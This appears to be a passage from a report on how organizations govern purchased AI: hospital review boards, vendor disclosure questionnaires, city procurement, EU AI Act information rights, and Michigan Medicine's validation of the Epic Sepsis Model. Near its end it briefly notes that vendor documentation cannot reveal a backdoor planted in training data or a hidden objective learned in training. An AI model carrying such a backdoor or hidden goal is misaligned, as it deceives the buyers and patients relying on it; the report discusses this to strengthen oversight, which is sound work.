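Measurement still seems weak in hospitals three years later. UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026) summarizes a survey of more than two dozen health system leaders that found significant gaps in validation, testing environments and measuring success. Duke University (2026) also describes gaps in how hospitals track and monitor AI tools. It uses a definition of a patient safety event that includes anything with the potential to cause harm, so a hospital that adopted it would count near misses as well as injuries. Reports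 from other hospitals could help too. According to Taylor's *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (2026), the patient safety organization ECRI has opened its reporting network to AI-related risks. If five hospitals each report one strange output from the same product, ECRI may see a pattern that no single board could have seen.

### What gets in the way

The most common obstacle was tension between responsible AI and profit, which 13 of the 17 interviewees described. Seven said colleagues saw governance as losing money because it slowed development. Three feared responsible AI work would be vulnerable in a downturn. Two, from finance and healthcare, said their organizations would not compromise on it even when it was expensive.

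Seven interviewees named problems with vendors and procurement, including the lack of standard reporting and uncertainty over who is liable for harm. Seven also named ongoing monitoring, which may matter just as much to a buyer. A board approves the version it has seen, and Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI pilot era is over for health systems* warns that a tool may perform differently six months after launch as the patient population changes. Monitoring also costs money few people plan for. One health system leader told DHInsights that each radiology tool for flagging urgent scans had brought permanent obligations to train physicians and maintain compliance structures, none of which appeared in the business case. A board could refuse to approve a tool until someone has agreed to pay for monitoring it.

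Six interviewees mentioned enforcement, which Hadley and colleagues describe as an especially serious problem where the board lacks go/no-go power. These counts of interviewees include people whose organizations had no board, and they don't measure how often an issue let a fault through.

### Published tallies

Few organizations publish what their committees decide. The clearest figures come from CommonSpirit Health, a system of 150 US hospitals that this report treats mainly as a deployer, although it has built some tools. Its 25-member committee had rejected 17 proposed uses by July 2026, according to the American Hospital Association, and its dashboard tracked 260 active AI tools. An earlier account in Becker's Hospital Review, *AI at CommonSpirit*, reported 230 live tools, up from about 160 two years before. The committee met every two weeks, and the dashboard also counted projects under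 review.

Seventeen refusals and 260 active tools would give a refusal rate of about 6 percent only if every active tool had gone through the committee and no approved tool had since been retired. The public figures also leave out proposals that the committee changed before approving, and those changes may be where it does the most good. CommonSpirit's chief information officer, Daniel Barchi, told Becker's Hospital Review that the refusals prove the system works. They show that the committee can refuse proposals, but judging whether it refused the right ones would require knowing what happened with the ones it approved.

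Evidence from other hospitals is fragmentary. WellSpan Health, which has nine hospitals, went from one AI tool to 21 in five years using go/no-go criteria, but the American Hospital Association does not say how many tools WellSpan refused. *The pilot we killed* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nebraska Medicine ended a pilot of a cancer registry tool after its accuracy levelled off near 80 percent. FMOL Health in Louisiana cancelled a billing tool before launch because installing it was far more complex than the vendor had said, according to *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25* (Becker's Hospital Review). In *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026), the common reasons for dropping a tool were that patients ignored it or that Epic, a large supplier of health record software, had made it redundant.

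Most of these withdrawals had little to do with harm. Hospitals stop using AI products mainly for the same reasons they would stop using any software. Only the Nebraska case was clearly about the model's accuracy, and the hospital could measure that problem because registry entries have correct answers.

Trinity College Dublin's *2025 Decoding AI Disclosure Report* (2025) found that companies published significantly more detail on their AI policies, board oversight, risk management and performance indicators than a year earlier. Review boards would be easier to judge if companies also published how many systems the boards examined, changed, refused and withdrew, and what faults emerged in the systems they had approved.

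### Binding power or advice

The argument for giving a review board binding power is that a product team with a launch date can ignore advice, and the people most likely to ignore it are the ones the board most needs to stop. When CommonSpirit was renegotiating its contract for an AI scribe, which drafts notes from a medical visit, the vendor could not meet CommonSpirit's requirements on patient data, and the committee dropped the vendor. An advisory group could have raised the same objection and been overruled.

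Binding power probably matters more to a deploying company than to a developer. A developer's board can ask for retraining, but the insurer's board can't change the weights if it finds the refusals tied to one repair firm. Its main leverage over the vendor is a credible threat not to buy the product or to stop using it.

Supporters of an advisory role worry about delay, which can also harm people. CommonSpirit uses a tool in its Arizona emergency departments to identify possible victims of human trafficking, and a long wait to approve a tool like that could leave some victims unnoticed. A year of checkpoints would be hard to justify for a low-risk tool. But a board can work quickly and keep its veto. Intermountain aims to go from idea to go/no-go decision within 30 days. It uses teams that evaluate, approve and carry out AI projects in their own areas, though this means they are partly judging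 their own work.

The other worry is that a manager who needs a board's permission has a reason to describe a project as safer than it is, whereas asking an adviser for help carries little risk. Some of Hadley and colleagues' interviewees said that staff resented institutional review boards as barriers to getting work done, and seven mentioned the perception that AI governance was just more bureaucracy. The worry is reasonable, though nobody in the study compared how many problems staff brought to each kind of board. People can also stay silent because they feel powerless. Some of McCormack and colleagues' interviewees had noticed bias but felt unable to act because leaders had dismissed earlier concerns.

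An organization can have different people advise on a tool and decide whether to deploy it. At Stanford Health Care, ethics researchers interview the people a proposed tool would affect and recommend changes, according to Stanford HEAL-AI's *Our Process*. A separate group that includes executives then decides whether to deploy it, according to *Stanford wields a 'FURM' test on AI* in Becker's Hospital Review. Clinicians can therefore speak frankly to the researchers without asking them for permission, but the separation is incomplete because the researchers write up what they hear. A committee's title doesn't reliably show whether it can stop a proposal. HealthLeaders describes an "advisory" committee that can send a proposal forward, return it for more work or decline it.

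Stopping a running system requires someone who can act faster than most boards can. Suppose the insurer's assistant handles 40,000 claims a year and a serious fault appears just after a board meeting. The assistant will process about 10,000 more claims before the next meeting if the board meets quarterly, and about 1,500 if it meets every two weeks. *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025) gives the example of a hospital that appointed clinical owners for a model that predicts length of stay and authorized them to stop its use if it behaved abnormally or raised safety concerns. A claims supervisor with the same authority could send the work back to human handlers that afternoon, and the board could decide later whether to restart the assistant.

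## What vendors disclose to the organizations that buy from them

A supervisor can stop an assistant only after someone notices a problem with it. Before a purchase, nearly everything a review board knows about a product comes from the vendor. The most detailed evidence on what vendors disclose comes from US local government, where hundreds of vendors have answered the same questions.

The GovAI Coalition formed in 2023 as a group of US state and local governments and has grown to more than 600 public-sector organizations. Its AI FactSheet contains 23 open-ended questions for vendors on topics such as the system's purpose, training data, performance and governance. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) analyses 39 FactSheets that vendors had completed by October 2025 and draws on interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

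### Thirty-nine completed sheets

Two researchers scored the sheets on a three-point scale published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group. A 1 means little or no relevant information, a 2 means partial disclosure and a 3 means substantive disclosure. The scale measures how much a vendor wrote, so a vendor could score well with false answers. The coalition's review doesn't catch false answers either, because it mostly checks that the sheet is complete.

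Vendors did best at explaining what their product is for, with 16 of 39 getting the top score on intended use and its limits. On training data, 22 got the lowest score and 10 the middle one, while the other 7 gave substantive answers. One vendor wrote that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images" without saying what the images were. The maker of a tool for reviewing building permits gave a better answer, saying it used historical project files from municipal permitting departments, but it didn't name the municipalities. A city in an earthquake zone therefore couldn't tell whether the training data included permits from similar places.

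Twenty-one vendors reported no performance results. Eighteen of them mentioned a metric, such as the word error rate of a transcription tool, but gave no number for it. Other vendors gave an overall score from a private test, and none used a public dataset that a buyer could use to test a competing product.

One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". To interpret that figure, a buyer has to know how many questions the vendor asked and what kind. If there were 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 96 percent, while with 5,000 it would be within about a point of 90. An average can also hide poor results on one kind of question. Suppose the insurer's vendor tested its claims assistant on a set that was 95 percent English and 5 percent Spanish. If the assistant got 94 percent of the English claims and 86 percent of the Spanish ones right, the vendor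 could truthfully advertise 93.6 percent accuracy, and the insurer couldn't tell from that figure that the assistant did 8 points worse in Spanish.

Some vendors answered the performance question with time savings, such as a 70 to 90 percent cut in the time it takes to write a report. Those savings matter to a budget officer, but a tool that writes inaccurate reports could save just as much time.

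### Why vendors leave things out

The coalition keeps completed sheets in a searchable registry, and a vendor generally has to submit one to join the coalition or sell to its members. Small firms therefore see the sheet partly as free advertising, and one vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. But they are also careful about what they disclose, because vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that anything they send a government may reach a competitor through a public records request. They were especially unwilling to describe their prompts and fine-tuning methods, which they regarded as their advantage over competitors.

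Other vendors couldn't answer even if they wanted to. Many had built their product on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and that company had never told them what was in the training data. Some suggested adding a list of common models to the form so that vendors could select the one they use. Even when a vendor doesn't know what is in the training data, naming the model seems clearly more useful to a buyer than a sentence about diverse data from the internet, because the buyer can look the model up.

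Buyers want different things from the sheet. A finance specialist at one city didn't care how the AI worked as long as it solved the problem, while an AI program manager at another reported always thinking about training data. A vendor writing for the finance specialist will leave out most of what the program manager needs.

### The sheet as an opening to dialogue

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that the FactSheet is still useful because agencies can use it to start a conversation with vendors. One vendor wrote that it manages bias through mandatory human review. An agency can then ask who the reviewers are, how many outputs each one checks in an hour and how often they overrule the system. A privacy specialist described a vendor that gave an imperfect but candid answer because it trusted the agency not to use the answer against it, and the two then worked on improving the system. The researchers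 advise the coalition not to certify products based on the sheets alone, and suggest adding pilots, independent audits and ways for agencies to share their experience as customers.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mostly from interviews. The interviewees came from organizations involved with the coalition, and the researchers volunteered there and worked with its leaders. The researchers didn't follow a group of sheets through to purchase to see how often a vague answer led to a question, or how often the question got a better answer. A conversation also does little for a buyer who doesn't know what to ask next.

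A private company may get more information from a vendor than these sheets contain. It can sign a confidentiality agreement and isn't subject to public records laws, which removes one of the vendors' main worries. A large insurer could reasonably expect to see test results that a vendor would never put in a public registry. But confidentiality doesn't help if the vendor never ran the test or never saw the training data. A company buying alone also loses the cities' ability to compare many vendors' answers to identical questions. The nine interviewed vendors all worked at firms with 200 employees or fewer, so the study can't show whether large vendors disclose more or are just better at filling in forms.

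### Purchases that nobody reviews

A questionnaire is useful only if the purchasing process includes it. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. They found that cities mostly acquire AI without the formal bidding process in which they would ask vendors for such information. Three of the researchers also worked on the FactSheet study, so the two studies are not entirely independent.

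When AI tools bypass a city's procurement department, the usual reason is price. Cities let employees buy inexpensive things on a government card without consulting the department, on the assumption that small purchases carry little risk. That assumption works badly for AI, because a free tool can still do harm. In one city, an employee had used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its maker.

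Cities also acquire AI in other ways. A company or foundation may donate it. A city may "piggyback" on a contract that another government negotiated, often without a chance to add its own terms. Vendors also add AI features to software the city already has under contract, and six interviewees described struggling to disable such features in products they depended on. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker.

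All of this could happen in a company, where employees also have payment cards and free accounts, and vendors update office software overnight. Companies don't have to hold public tenders, so they may have even fewer points where someone has to ask a question, but they have more freedom to close the gaps. One of the cities sends anything involving an outside vendor, including donations, through central review, and another built its AI review into its online purchasing system. A company could do the same with its expense system and could stop employees from installing software without approval.

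Vendors sometimes withhold information that buyers ask for. City employees told Johnson and colleagues that vendors cited intellectual property to avoid completing a FactSheet, and refused to break down accuracy by demographic group or to say whether they would train on the city's data. In a city that required an AI review, an IT director turned down a product after its vendor called basic performance figures "proprietary". In other cities the reviewers had no authority to refuse a purchase, and the purchases often went ahead. Cities also had to sign a contract before they could use a product behind a paywall, so several employees learned what they should have negotiated only after the harm had appeared.

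Some employees got the numbers they asked for but couldn't interpret them. One privacy manager's department asked vendors for an R-squared value, which measures how closely a model's predictions fit the data, but the manager didn't know what value would be good enough. Disclosure worked better when it led directly to a decision. The maker of an autonomous drone told one city about its limitations, and the city rewrote its usage policy to keep the drone out of environments where it was inaccurate.

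### How far along the chain a company can see

Even an honest vendor leaves blanks, partly because each company can see only so far along its supply chain. Cobbe, Veale and Singh call this limit the "accountability horizon". For the insurer to learn about the model's training data, the developer has to tell the vendor and the vendor has to pass it on. Either may be unwilling, or may have signed a contract that forbids it.

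The insurer's knowledge and leverage usually both end with the vendor. It can withhold payment from the vendor, but it can't demand anything from the model's developer because they have no contract. The developer, in turn, may not know which insurers use its model through a vendor's product, so it may be unable to warn them if it discovers a serious fault.

Companies often rely on trust for what they cannot see themselves. Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Exploration of Trust Dynamics in LLM Supply Chains*, interviewed 71 people at 10 organizations that develop, deploy or use large language models. The findings are preliminary, and three of the five researchers worked at ServiceNow, a business software company. Some buyers said they trusted a vendor's language model because they had trusted its older machine-learning products, though one of them wondered whether this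 was a bad thing. A vendor's record with older products is reasonable evidence that it responds to customers and honours its contracts. But the new product may contain a model from a company the buyer has never dealt with, and the vendor's record is little evidence of how well that model handles Spanish, for example.

Other organizations didn't trust the product but might buy it anyway to keep up with competitors. One participant described an "inherent trust" that a problem would be somebody else's further down the line. The same assumption leaves work unclaimed between departments inside a firm. Balayn and colleagues suggest that companies close to each other in the chain could aim for informed trust, while distant ones could accept "blind" trust. Some blind trust is probably unavoidable, since the insurer can't audit every data supplier. But it is much safer when someone closer to the source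 has checked, and the vendors who filled in the FactSheets often had no way to check.

### What developers publish for everyone

A buyer that can't learn about the underlying model from its vendor can still read what the model's developer publishes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 items, with one point for each item adequately disclosed. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may come from changes to the scoring, because 55 of the items were new, only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had made several stricter.

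The scores on particular topics are more useful to a buyer. Developers earned 15 percent of the available points on the properties of their training data, and eight of the 13 earned none. These properties include the mix of languages, which the insurer would want to know before using a model on Spanish claims. Developers earned 31 percent on how they acquired the data. They also disclosed little about what happens after release, earning 25 percent on usage data and 29 percent on impact, which includes who uses the model and in which products. An insurer would therefore struggle to find out whether other insurers rely on the same model and could share their experience with it. Even IBM and Writer, two of the most open companies in the index, reported that they lack information from deployers about how much customers use their models and for what.

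Twelve of the 13 developers published results on their model's capabilities, but only two released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. A model tends to do better on questions it has already seen than on new ones, and a buyer can't tell from the score whether the model had seen the test questions.

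Developers that sell mainly to businesses did best. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66, but Amazon, the fourth in the group, scored only 39, so the pattern rests on three firms. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more disclosure because they take on the model's risks. This is encouraging for deploying companies, since it implies that developers respond to what buyers want. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models are far more widely used, each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model. The index covers flagship models as of May 2025, and all of these companies have released newer ones since.

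Developers who give their models away have different reasons for leaving things out. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and 95 who build such models into software. Only 22 percent of the producers said they fully documented more than four-fifths of their models. About 65 percent said time pressure often or always got in the way, while about 13 percent said the same of worries about competitors. Producers of free models have less to protect than vendors who sell to cities, but they may also be more willing to admit to lacking time than to withholding information.

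Among the users, 42 percent listed performance that falls short of the published claims as one of their top three concerns. Only 31 percent had traced a model's ancestry further back than its immediate parent, even though developers routinely make models by modifying other models. Fifteen percent checked what a model was built on by auditing it by hand or inspecting its weights. All the users could download the weights, so lack of access did not stop the rest. Only 7 percent of the producers and 5 percent of the users whom the researchers contacted responded, so the percentages are rough. When documentation was missing, users searched elsewhere, ran small tests or switched to another model. A company halfway through a three-year contract can still search and test, but it cannot easily switch.

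### What a buyer has a legal right to receive

In the EU, a deployer's right to information depends on how the AI Act classifies the system it bought, and is fullest for high-risk systems. For these, Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy and how that was measured, and the known circumstances in which it could cause harm. The instructions must also explain how to interpret the output, oversee the system and collect its logs. They must describe the system's performance for particular groups of people and give relevant information about the training and test data only "when appropriate". That qualifier leaves providers some discretion over training data, one of the subjects the American vendors wrote least about. Article 13 doesn't require providers to hand over the weights or the data itself.

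Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models, which can serve many different products, to give documentation to companies that build on them. The documentation covers the model's architecture and size, its acceptable uses, and the type and origin of the training data, subject to protection for trade secrets. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough for the Act to treat it as a systemic risk. The insurer bought a finished assistant, so Article 53 entitles it only to the public summary of the training data and doesn't require its vendor to pass on anything more.

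Not all of these duties apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amendment called the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The delay was partly meant to give companies the technical standards and guidelines before the requirements begin, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The law firm VdA gives a later date for AI embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices. The duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, with penalties from August 2026, as Wan and colleagues note. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025.

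| What the company has | What it has a right to receive | From when |
|---|---|---|
| A stand-alone high-risk system, such as a hiring tool | Article 13 instructions from the provider | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI embedded in a regulated product | Article 13 instructions from the provider | 2 August 2028 |
| Its own system, built on a general-purpose model | Article 53 documentation from the developer | 2 August 2025 for new models |
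| Any product containing a general-purpose model | The public summary of the training data | 2 August 2025 for new models |

In December 2026, a company that buys a hiring tool has no right under Article 13 to know how accurate it is. The National Law Review lists employment, education and credit assessment among the postponed uses. The insurer may never gain that right for its claims assistant, which handles burst-pipe claims, because the insurance entry in the Act's list of high-risk uses covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies.

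Until the law requires more, a deploying company has to get the information through its contract. It could copy the list in Article 13 into the agreement and strike out "when appropriate". A vendor that also sells high-risk systems will have to produce similar material by the end of 2027, so it may not object much. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain kinds of bias, which may make it easier for companies to look for some problems themselves.

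### What an honest and complete document would reveal

Suppose the insurer's vendor writes down everything it knows about the assistant, and the developer does the same for the underlying model. The insurer would learn how little Spanish the model was trained on and, if anyone had tested it, how much less accurate it is in Spanish. It would also learn which model the assistant is built on and whether that model had already seen the questions used for its published test scores. If a researcher later found a fault in the model, the insurer could check whether its own product was affected. The model's identity and its prior exposure to test questions are especially worth asking about because a buyer can hardly discover them by testing.

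The refusals tied to one repair firm are harder to disclose. A complete document would mention that the vendor fine-tuned the model on old fraud files, and an alert reader might ask whether the model had learned to distrust the businesses named in them. But the vendor can't list the firm, because it doesn't know that the model picked up the name. The same goes for a backdoor that an outsider planted in the training data, or a hidden objective that training produced without anyone intending or noticing it. Finding such behaviour requires investigating the model, and the vendor's paperwork can be accurate even if nobody has done so.

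A vendor also cannot report how well its product works on cases it has never seen. It might have tested the assistant on Spanish-language car claims from Mexico, while the insurer receives plumbing claims from Spain. The accuracy figure would be true, but the insurer would have to run its own claims through the assistant to find out whether the figure holds for them.

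## How a hospital tested a vendor's sepsis model

In the best-known example of a buyer checking a vendor's accuracy figure on its own cases, Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, tested the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic, the health records company, had both trained the model and sold it with its software. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the model, although there was little independent evidence on how well it worked.

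Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. The model combines vital signs, laboratory results, medications and other entries in a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100, which it updates every 15 to 20 minutes. The software alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital sets. Epic suggested between 5 and 8, and Michigan's hospital operations committee chose 6.

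### What the hospital's own records showed

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the model's scores with patient outcomes in 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019. They needed the scores and a rule, built from federal definitions, for deciding afterwards which patients had developed sepsis. They did not need the model's weights or training data, so the same test would work on a risk score that a doctor had written down by hand.

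Their main measure was the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, but the researchers found 0.63.

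MedCity News (2021) described this as classifying patients correctly 63 percent of the time, which is a common misreading. Only 7 percent of these hospitalizations involved sepsis, so a useless model that never raised an alert would have classified 93 percent of them correctly.

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the model flags, and it depends on the threshold. At Michigan's threshold of 6, the model flagged 843 of 2,552 cases, a sensitivity of 33 percent, and missed the other 67 percent. Per 1,000 hospitalizations, the results look like this:

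| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Staff would have had to check about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis. Of the 22 patients the model correctly flagged, only about 5 had not received antibiotics promptly. Clinicians had already acted on the other 17, so those alerts added little.

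### Why the vendor's figure was higher

Epic had defined sepsis differently. Its developers identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way learns to recognize sepsis at about the time doctors do. Karandeep Singh, who helped lead the Michigan study, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that mattered to hospitals or patients.

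Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the timing mattered, using 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, but 0.62, close to the 2021 result, when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded scores from after a clinician had started testing or treating, it fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Part of that last drop may reflect how little information the record contains early in a stay. But the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis.

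This was a model-level problem, since Epic's choice of inputs and outcome affected every customer. Michigan's researchers found strong evidence of it by changing which scores they counted, without inspecting the model's internals, but fixing it was up to Epic.

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do first. Epic also said, in correspondence described in Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, that the researchers had failed to acknowledge two published studies of the model.

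The threshold can explain some of the false alarms but not the low AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. Moving the threshold or rescaling every score doesn't change that ranking. A higher threshold would also have missed even more cases. Epic had a better point when it said that the model would probably have caught 183 patients (the 5 per 1,000 above) whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. An alert could have mattered a great deal for those patients. But the model raised about 38 alerts for each of them, and nurses who have learned that most alerts are false may not act on a correct one.

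Other hospitals got mixed results. Cull and colleagues found an AUC of 0.83 using diagnostic codes, and 44 percent lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced alerts based on the model. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) warn in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that this before-and-after comparison may be biased, because staff looking harder for sepsis also find milder cases. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested the model in two county emergency departments in Texas and, like other evaluators, found that it performed poorly (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*). The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and other illnesses were more common. A good result at one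 hospital is therefore weak evidence that the model will work at another with sicker patients.

### Who noticed, and when

Nurses at Michigan reported getting too many alerts before the researchers published their results. In response, the hospital's committee for clinical AI paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after the hospital's first COVID-19 hospitalization, according to Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 percent around the start of the pandemic. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker. Some of the extra alerts may therefore have been right, but the committee didn't need to settle that before pausing them.

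The committee acted on a surge in alerts. In a study published in June 2021, about three years after Epic released the model, researchers established that it had ranked patients poorly even before the pandemic. Singh, one of the researchers, also chaired the committee at the health system's request, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Few deploying companies have a committee chair who can also run a study of this size.

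Michigan still used the model after the finding. The original version was triggering alerts again by the time the hospital replaced it with a new one in late 2024. A hospital might reasonably keep a weak model if it has nothing better, but a published validation doesn't determine what a hospital does on its wards.

### The second version

Epic released a second version in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported, based on company documents, that Epic now recommended training the model on a hospital's own data before clinical use and was adopting a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Both changes addressed weaknesses that outside researchers had identified.

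The new version is better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it to their own patients. The AUC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, and fell only slightly when the researchers excluded scores generated after clinicians had begun to act. The original version, still running in the background, had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same visits.

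Michigan's staff would still get about 190 alerts per 1,000 visits from the new version, around 25 of them correct, at a threshold that catches 60 percent of cases. The original raised 181 per 1,000 hospitalizations and caught a third of cases, although the studies defined sepsis differently and the newer one includes emergency patients who went home. The 60 percent also leaves out patients who became septic in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model gives no reliable score that early. They made up 30 percent of Michigan's sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower the share of cases caught to about 42 percent, though an alert may add little for someone who is obviously ill on arrival.

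Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60 percent of cases, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected.

Dutta and colleagues tested the new version more safely, before Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, considered whether to use it. The health system ran the model silently, with no alerts to clinicians, on 198,494 visits in 2024. A silent test also gives cleaner results, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order the tests and antibiotics that later count as evidence of sepsis. The AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. The overall figure includes emergency patients who went home. They made up more than two-thirds of all visits, and those with minor injuries are fairly easy to score as low risk.

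The AUC also depends on whether researchers count patients or scores. A three-day stay produces almost 300 scores, and the usual method keeps only the highest. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent test of the new version, without tuning, at three Massachusetts hospitals. The usual method gave an AUC of 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When the researchers checked each hour whether a high score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly count is closer to what a nurse on the ward would experience. Tuning would probably help, since the four systems in Wong and colleagues' study did better on a similar measure.

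Many hospitals have not switched to the new version. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organizations still used the original. Others had turned the alerts off, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*.

### How many hospitals test what they use

*Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) found that 65 percent of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 79 percent got models from their records vendor, 61 percent had tested accuracy on their own data, and 44 percent had tested for bias, meaning different error rates for different groups of patients. Hospitals that built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger system were more likely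 to test.

The 44 percent reported in headlines such as Tradeoffs' *Lots of hospitals using AI, few testing for bias* (2025) seems to count only hospitals that had tested most or all of their models for bias. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal analysis by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), reports the same 44 percent for that group in 2023, plus another 29 percent that had tested some or a few. By 2024, 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI, and 80 percent of those got at least some of it from their records vendor. The share that had tested most or all of their models had risen to 71 percent for accuracy and 57 percent for bias.

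Those averages hide large differences between hospitals:

| Hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 | Tested most or all models for accuracy | Tested most or all models for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | 59% | 47% |
| Customers of the leading records vendor | 80% | 64% |
| Customers of other records vendors | 52% | 45% |

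Only about 3 percent of hospitals said they had tested none of their models for accuracy. Another 15 percent answered "don't know", as did 21 percent when asked about bias. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health technology, usually the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone tested a model, any results are unlikely to have influenced many decisions. Three-quarters of hospitals named more than one group as accountable for evaluation, which may partly explain the "don't know" answers.

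About half of the hospitals responded, and the survey had no question about how thorough the tests were, so a hospital that looked at 50 scores in an afternoon could give the same answer as one that repeated the Michigan study.

### What this kind of test requires

Michigan could test the model because it knew, at least roughly, who had developed sepsis, but the number of cases depends on the definition used. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same visits and found 5,832, 3,881 or 2,366 cases, with AUCs from 0.85 to 0.94. A hospital should choose its definition before it sees the results. Wong and colleagues also note that the definition in their 2026 study includes only patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics. A test using that definition would not count a case that both the doctors and the model missed.

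A hospital also needs enough sepsis cases to test a model. The two critical access hospitals in Mass General Brigham's system had 11,215 visits during the study but only 19 sepsis cases under the strictest of the three definitions. If a model caught 11 of 19, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 77 percent. Hospitals in a larger system can pool their records, but an independent hospital would have to wait years or find partners.

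A hospital also needs people to do the analysis. The 2021 Michigan paper had twelve authors, including doctors, nurses and engineers. A small hospital could manage with far fewer, especially if Epic or another hospital shared the code, but it would still need someone who could extract the scores, identify the sepsis cases and notice that late scores made the model look more accurate than it was.

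Clinical notes drafted by AI scribes are much harder to test. Two good notes of the same visit can differ in almost every sentence, so a reviewer has no single correct note to compare with the draft. The most dangerous error may be an omission, such as leaving out chest pain that the patient mentioned once, and a reviewer can find it only by checking the note against a recording of the visit.

Suppose a hospital has clinicians compare 400 notes with recordings, which takes about 67 hours at ten minutes each. If they find 8 serious errors, the true rate is probably between 1 and 4 percent. That estimate is useful, but 8 errors are too few to show whether the tool does worse with Spanish-speaking patients or in one specialty, and two reviewers may disagree about which errors are serious.

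The national figures on local testing don't cover generative AI tools. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (2025) describes survey questions about local tests of predictive AI, so a hospital could truthfully report testing every model without having checked a single AI-written note. According to *Hospital market concentration and hospital adoption of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the 2025 survey did ask about generative AI, including up to eight uses and whether each tool came from the records vendor.

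A hospital can still test the parts of a note that have a definite answer. It could automatically compare every drug and dose in the AI's draft with the prescriptions in the patient's record and have a pharmacist review the mismatches. This would catch a wrong dose but not the missing chest pain.

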